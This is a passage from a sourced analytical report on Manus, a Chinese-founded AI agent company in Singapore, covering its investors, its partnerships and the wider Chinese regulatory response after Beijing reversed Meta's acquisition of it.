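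Anthropic said in October that it was clarifying the 2025 policy, not introducing a new ban, according to The Geek's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян*. The article, written for Russian readers, explains that nationality alone does not bar someone who lives in a supported country and works for an independent local company. It is less clear whether an owner's nationality or place of residence matters. Xiao has been based in Singapore but now also travels to China and has a company there.

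If Anthropic counts the founders as Chinese, its policy probably covers Manus, because the founders, Tencent and the other Chinese investors together are likely to own more than half of the company. If Anthropic counts only companies based in China, Manus may be below the ownership limit. No public report says that Anthropic has cut Manus off or given it an exemption.

Enforcement has been uneven. The Financial Times found that the Chinese financial company Ant had given employees Claude accounts through its Singapore entity, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. Anthropic has responded by checking for signs such as the time zone of a user's computer. Manus would be easier to identify than an employee with a personal account, because its ownership has been in the news for a year and it would need a lot of computing,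 so Anthropic almost certainly knows if Manus still buys Claude directly.

If Manus lost access to Claude, it could still use other American companies' models in Singapore. Anthropic said in July that it was the only leading AI developer that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies abroad. Other developers might later adopt similar rules. Switching would take time and might reduce quality, since engineers tune an agent's instructions and error handling to particular models. But Manus has used several models since its launch, so it is better prepared to switch than a company that built everything around one.

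### Does Tencent's Pentagon listing matter?

The US Defense Department added Tencent to a list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, a decision Tencent called a mistake. The listing mainly affects the department's own purchases. It does not stop American companies from selling to Tencent or ordinary customers from buying its services.

An American law passed in 2023 has barred the department from signing new contracts with listed companies, or companies they control, since 30 June 2026. From 30 June 2027, the law also bars the department from buying their products through other suppliers.

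For Manus, the main question is again whether Tencent has control. A passive stake of 15% or 20% would probably not give it control, but strong vetoes or several board seats could make that less certain. Either way, the direct loss would be small, because Manus sells mostly to individuals and businesses and has no known business with the American military. Manus could lose more from other customers. A defence supplier, or a bank that checks who owns its vendors, might reject Manus because of Tencent even where the law allows the purchase.

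### Oppo and the return to China

Manus has at least one route to customers that does not depend on Tencent. Under the October partnership, Oppo is adding Manus's agent to its phone assistant, AI Mind Pilot, as a new Agent Mode. The assistant can work with files and photos stored on the phone, according to InOut Viajes, a Spanish travel site that carried the announcement. A user planning a trip could ask it to find flight tickets, hotel bookings and restaurant reservations in different apps and combine them with information from the web into a daily itinerary.

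Zhang Tao, the Manus co-founder in charge of products, described phones as a natural platform for personal agents. Oppo controls its phones' operating system, so its partnership with Manus can give the agent access to other apps' information, which Manus would struggle to get as an ordinary app. Manus depends on Oppo for that access, and the companies have not published the financial terms or said how long the agreement lasts.

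The partnership is also some evidence that Manus is independent of Tencent, because a shareholder with firm control might have tried to block a possible rival to Xiaowei. But Tencent may have had no objection, since it also benefits as an owner if Manus does well on phones.

Manus is preparing a separate product for mainland China, where it is starting almost from scratch. Lianhe Zaobao reported that on the day Manus announced the October funding, it advertised 17 jobs, all in Beijing, in product development, engineering, operations and marketing. Xiao said the company had received more than a thousand résumés within a day of launching Manus 2.0.

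Xiao also registered a new company in the city on 30 November, Beijing Butterfly Xinsheng Technology ("xinsheng" means new life), and is its only shareholder and legal representative, according to company records cited by 东方财富网. Its registered capital is 1,000 yuan (about $150), and its stated business includes developing AI applications. World Journal says observers see it as a step towards the Chinese market and think a new company would be more flexible than the original Beijing Butterfly Effect, whose history includes the blocked acquisition.

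Xiao personally owns the new company, so Tencent and the other investors have no direct share in it. This is unusual for a company that is supposed to serve Manus. The group's earlier Beijing subsidiary, Red Butterfly, belonged entirely to a Hong Kong company called Butterfly Effect, according to etnet, and had $10 million in registered capital by September 2024.

One possible reason is that China limits foreign ownership in many internet businesses. Groups with foreign shareholders often put their Chinese licences in a company owned by a Chinese founder, then use contracts to give the group control of that company and its profits. Xiao's new company would suit such an arrangement, or it could become part of the proposed joint venture. It may also be an empty company that he registered in case Manus needed it. Manus has not explained what the company is for, and no such contracts are public.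 If there are none, Tencent's stake in Manus would give it no claim to what Xiao's company earns in China.

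## What did the case change for Chinese-founded AI companies with foreign investors?

The case showed that a Chinese-founded company could move to Singapore and still need Beijing's consent to sell itself. In the same months, Chinese regulators told leading AI companies to get approval before taking American money, discouraged offshore companies from listing in Hong Kong, and began to control AI specialists' foreign travel. Of these measures, the limit on American money has the clearest link to Manus. Founders have kept leaving for Singapore, though more quietly, and there is little sign that Beijing has since reversed another completed deal.

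### Singapore-washing

"Singapore-washing" is a critical term for moving a Chinese company's headquarters to Singapore to make it seem less Chinese. Companies do this to raise money abroad and to distance themselves legally and politically from Beijing, according to AFP's *How China block of AI deal could stop ‘Singapore-washing’*. The founders typically set up a Singapore company, move the technology and key staff into it, and then offer its shares to foreign investors or buyers.

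Hundreds of Chinese companies have moved their headquarters to Singapore, many of them simply to expand abroad, according to the Financial Times' *Will Chinese companies still move to Singapore after Manus crackdown?* In 2024, shortly after stepping down as prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong said they were welcome as long as they were open about where they came from.

Manus originally planned to send only a small team to Singapore to deal with the United States, a source with knowledge of the company told AFP. AFP's *Caught between great powers* (2026) reports that the company moved all its operations after an unexpected American investigation into Benchmark's investment.

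Even before the Manus case, moving to Singapore did not always free a Chinese-founded company from Chinese regulators. The fast-fashion retailer Shein moved its headquarters there in 2021 but still needed their approval to list its shares overseas. With Manus, Beijing went further and undid a sale that had already closed. HK Park, who advises on investment screening at the Washington firm Crumpton Global, told the Financial Times that incorporating in Singapore was "no longer a regulatory shield". Park added that American scrutiny of companies with Chinese links had already begun to weaken the strategy.

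Some analysts blame Manus and Meta more than the strategy of moving to Singapore. Grace Shao, who writes about Chinese AI, said companies were supposed to plan such a move well in advance, not make it at the last minute, according to Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called the sale to Meta, less than six months after the move, "quite bold".

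Their argument depends partly on whether Beijing had accepted the move to Singapore. Semafor writes that Manus reportedly got approval for it, while Reuters' sources said Manus never asked. If Manus had approval, Beijing objected mainly to the sale and might have left alone a company that moved without selling to an American rival. If Manus never asked, the case doesn't show what would have happened to a company that asked first.

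### Beijing's measures in 2026

Only two of the five main measures reported in 2026 have a published official text. The others are known from unnamed sources.

| Reported or published | Measure | Official text | Link to Manus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March | Regulators discourage offshore companies from listing in Hong Kong | None cited | Possible, but the measure covers many industries |
| 24 April | AI companies need approval to take American money | None cited | Direct, according to unnamed sources |
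| 26 May, widened by late September | AI specialists need approval to travel abroad | None cited | Not necessarily linked |
| 1 June | New rules on Chinese investment abroad | State Council Order No. 837 | Rules cover moves like Manus's, but the State Council passed them before the April order |
| 16 October | Draft export controls on AI | Commerce ministry Announcement 48 | One provision would cover a similar sale |

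Three days before the April order, Bloomberg's *China to curb US investment in tech companies after Meta deal* reported that the NDRC and other agencies had told several private companies, including the AI developers Moonshot AI and StepFun, to reject American capital unless the government explicitly approved it. Moonshot was trying to raise up to $1 billion at the time, so the instruction could affect its fundraising.

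Regulators planned a slightly different limit for ByteDance, which would need the government's permission before approving sales of existing shares to American investors. Such sales bring the company no new money, but they let employees and early investors cash out. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the restrictions stemmed from Meta's purchase of Manus. None of the companies or agencies commented, but the sources' account is still the best evidence that the case caused a particular measure.

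**Hong Kong listings.** "Red chips" are companies registered offshore with their businesses in China. In March, regulators were discouraging them from applying to list in Hong Kong but had not banned it, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Clamps Down on Key Route to Hong Kong IPOs After Boom* (2026). Both that article and Khaleej Times' *Hong Kong IPO pipeline set to suffer amid Beijing's scrutiny* (2026) report that regulators told some red chips to move their legal home back to China first.

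This can make it harder for foreign investors to get their money out. A lawyer explained in ION Analytics' *Chinese regulators tighten red-chip IPOs control to close longstanding loopholes* that someone who sells shares in a company incorporated in China may have to comply with the country's foreign-exchange rules. The authorities can then see more about who is leaving and how much money they are taking out. StepFun was already unwinding its overseas entities in April, a process that could take months and bring a large tax bill.

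Regulators were reviewing Meta's purchase when the listing limits became public, so they may have been thinking of Manus. But they had reasons to act apart from Manus. They wanted to know how companies used the money they raised, and they were paying close attention to biotechnology as well as AI.

In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that leading AI specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reported that by late September the requirement also covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips.

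These controls are separate from the restrictions on Xiao and Ji, which concerned one investigation. China had long required nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies to get permission to travel, and in 2026 it extended the practice to private AI companies. Officials became more worried about losing talent after Meta bought Manus, but The Business Times, carrying a Bloomberg report, says the travel controls are "not necessarily linked" to the case.

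### The new rules on moving abroad

The Regulation on Outbound Investment took effect on 1 July. Its stated aims include protecting investors' rights and China's "sovereignty, security and development interests", according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on outbound investment* (2026). The American law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *Regulation on Outbound Investment* (2026) how the regulation applies to Singapore-washing.

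In the Manus case, the authorities had to treat the sale to Meta as an indirect investment in China. Under the new regulation, if a founder in Beijing transfers an agent's code to a new Singapore company, that transfer counts as outbound investment even before an American company buys the Singapore one. The authorities can review the transfer if it may affect national security. They can also review a Chinese owner's later sale of overseas assets.

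The penalties include a fine of 0.5% to 1% of the investment. The fine on a $100 million investment would be at most $1 million, which a successful startup could easily afford. Losing the profits and having to sell the assets would hurt much more.

The regulation also covers staff transfers. A Reuters story in The Financial Express, *China tightens overseas investment rules after blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026), describes it as a ban on moving staff abroad in sensitive fields without approval. The clause it quotes is narrower and bars investors from using methods such as "sending technical personnel across borders" to transfer technology or data that China prohibits from export. The restriction therefore depends on what the engineers know and whether it is on a controlled list.

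The State Council passed this regulation on 17 April, ten days before the order to Meta, according to Freshfields' *PRC's First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026), so the order cannot have caused it. Meta's purchase in December may have influenced the drafting. But Han Shen Lin of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Reuters that much of the text consolidates existing ministry rules, and that its most important feature is a set of tools for retaliating against American restrictions.

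The October draft would lengthen the list of controlled technologies. It covers 23 AI technologies, including agents, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The list in force in April gave little basis for treating Manus's technology as restricted, so adding agents could strengthen the authorities' argument in a similar case.

The ministry allowed a month for comments on the draft but required companies to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately. Companies must register when, for example, a foreign entity becomes the owner or actual controller of Chinese technology. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that this "effectively codifies the Manus case", because the authorities could use export controls to stop a similar sale even if the company had moved abroad.

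That may be true of the provision, but the Manus case doesn't explain the whole draft, which also covers solar and biomedical technology. China has updated the list regularly since 2001, and it added algorithms in 2020 after the American government threatened to ban TikTok. The ministry said the new AI controls would prevent misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure.

### Have founders stopped leaving?

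Several analysts expected the case to frighten founders. Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University (NTU) said Beijing wanted to signal clearly that it would stop talent, technology, data and capital from leaking abroad, according to NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026). Sherlock Xia, of the law firm Yenlex, told AFP that companies could no longer shed a Chinese identity by relocating. In May, *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reported that founders were cancelling plans to move abroad or raise money in the United States and Europe.

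Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, told the Financial Times that the case might deter established AI companies, but that founders who needed foreign capital had few alternatives. He said they would have to leave China earlier, before they were visible or successful.

So far the evidence supports Hendrichs. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country*, written in late November or soon after, found that founders were still moving to Singapore but had become more discreet. Some arrived with little more than an idea and gave up Chinese subsidies to build abroad from the start. Others formed companies with founders of several nationalities. Meanwhile, some prominent AI companies that hoped to list in China moved their holding companies back from places like the Cayman Islands.

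The article relies on interviews and examples, so it doesn't show whether total departures rose or fell. But it suggests that Beijing's travel controls may have backfired, since several new arrivals in Singapore gave the restrictions on relatives as a reason not to go back.

Leaving early may also offer less protection than these founders hope. One of the companies in the article is registered in Singapore and has Chinese and Singaporean leaders, but contractors in Chengdu do most of its engineering. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warned in June that even temporary stays in China by a company's founders might bring the company under the outbound investment regulation. Engineering work done in Chengdu seems to create a stronger connection to China than a founder's visits.

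Founders may stay in China for practical reasons rather than because they are afraid to leave. Wu reports in *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* that several found it easier to build a company there because they had better networks and a larger pool of engineers. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, returned to China after finishing a doctorate in the United States in 2019, long before the Manus case.

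Manus did not have to leave Singapore, where it still has more than a hundred employees, according to 林's December report in Lianhe Zaobao. Beijing evidently objected more to American ownership than to a Singapore office, at least after Chinese investors regained control of the company's shares.

### Do American funds still invest?

It is much harder to tell whether American investors have pulled out. Founders still have a strong incentive to seek them. The bosses of the Singapore company with engineers in Chengdu reckon their company would be worth 10 to 15 times as much in the United States as in China. They recently went there to look for investors, but their trip doesn't show that Americans are still willing to invest.

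Manus's own October round offers only a hint. Benchmark was not among the investors Manus named, but its reasons are not public.

Chinese AI stocks have also fallen. The Hindustan Times reported that by late November, shares in MiniMax and Zhipu were down 91% and 85% from their highs for the year, so American funds might have invested less even if Beijing had never asked companies to seek approval. The April instructions were private, so the list of investors in a funding round doesn't show whether regulators refused anyone.

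### Has Beijing reversed another completed deal?

Beijing presents its controls as lawful protection of national security. On this view, as the Singapore international studies school RSIS (2026) summarises it, a deal's paperwork matters less than whether the deal transfers a strategic capability abroad. The April order had a basis in the published 2021 review rules, though the authorities never explained how those rules applied to Manus.

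Such an order can arrive after a buyer has already paid. Morgan Lewis warns that a buyer may discover a Chinese claim on a company's technology that the seller never mentioned, and that the next buyer will discover it too and offer less. Lawyers can now check the new regulation, but according to Mayer Brown, the detailed rules on the thresholds for a security review had still not been issued in June.

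The next big case was less drastic because the deal had not closed, so the buyer had nothing to give back. On 5 November, the Swiss engineering group ABB said China had prohibited the $5.4 billion sale of its robotics business to the Japanese investor SoftBank. The Straits Times' *China blocks SoftBank’s US$5.4 billion takeover of engineering group ABB’s robotics division* (2026), a Reuters story, calls it the second major deal China blocked in 2026, after Manus. If Reuters' count is complete, Meta's purchase was the only major completed deal Beijing had reversed in 2026 up to that point.

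ABB confirmed that the office that issued the April order also blocked the sale of its robotics business to SoftBank, according to Mint's *Why Beijing blocked SoftBank’s $5.4 billion ABB Robotics deal?* But that business had a far more obvious connection to China than Manus did. ABB has its global robotics headquarters in Shanghai, and China provides about 30% of the business. ABB and SoftBank are considering leaving the Chinese operations out of the sale, 林 reports. Meta could not have done the same with Manus, which had already closed its Chinese offices.

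A week earlier, OPay, a Singapore-based payments company that works mainly in Nigeria, had abandoned a $304 million share sale in New York after setting the price. Nairametrics' *Chinese regulatory inquiry forced OPay to halt $300 million US IPO* (2026) reports that OPay blamed an inquiry in a foreign jurisdiction it did not name, and that unnamed sources told Bloomberg the inquiry came from a Chinese regulator.

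Unlike Manus, OPay is not an AI company, and it was selling shares to the public rather than to a single foreign buyer. But it has no operations or revenue in mainland China, and its only reported link to the country is its founder, Zhou Yahui. If Bloomberg's sources are right, a Chinese founder may be enough to attract an inquiry even when the product, staff and customers are elsewhere. That would worry the founders now starting companies in Singapore from scratch, who are relying on having nothing in China for regulators to claim.
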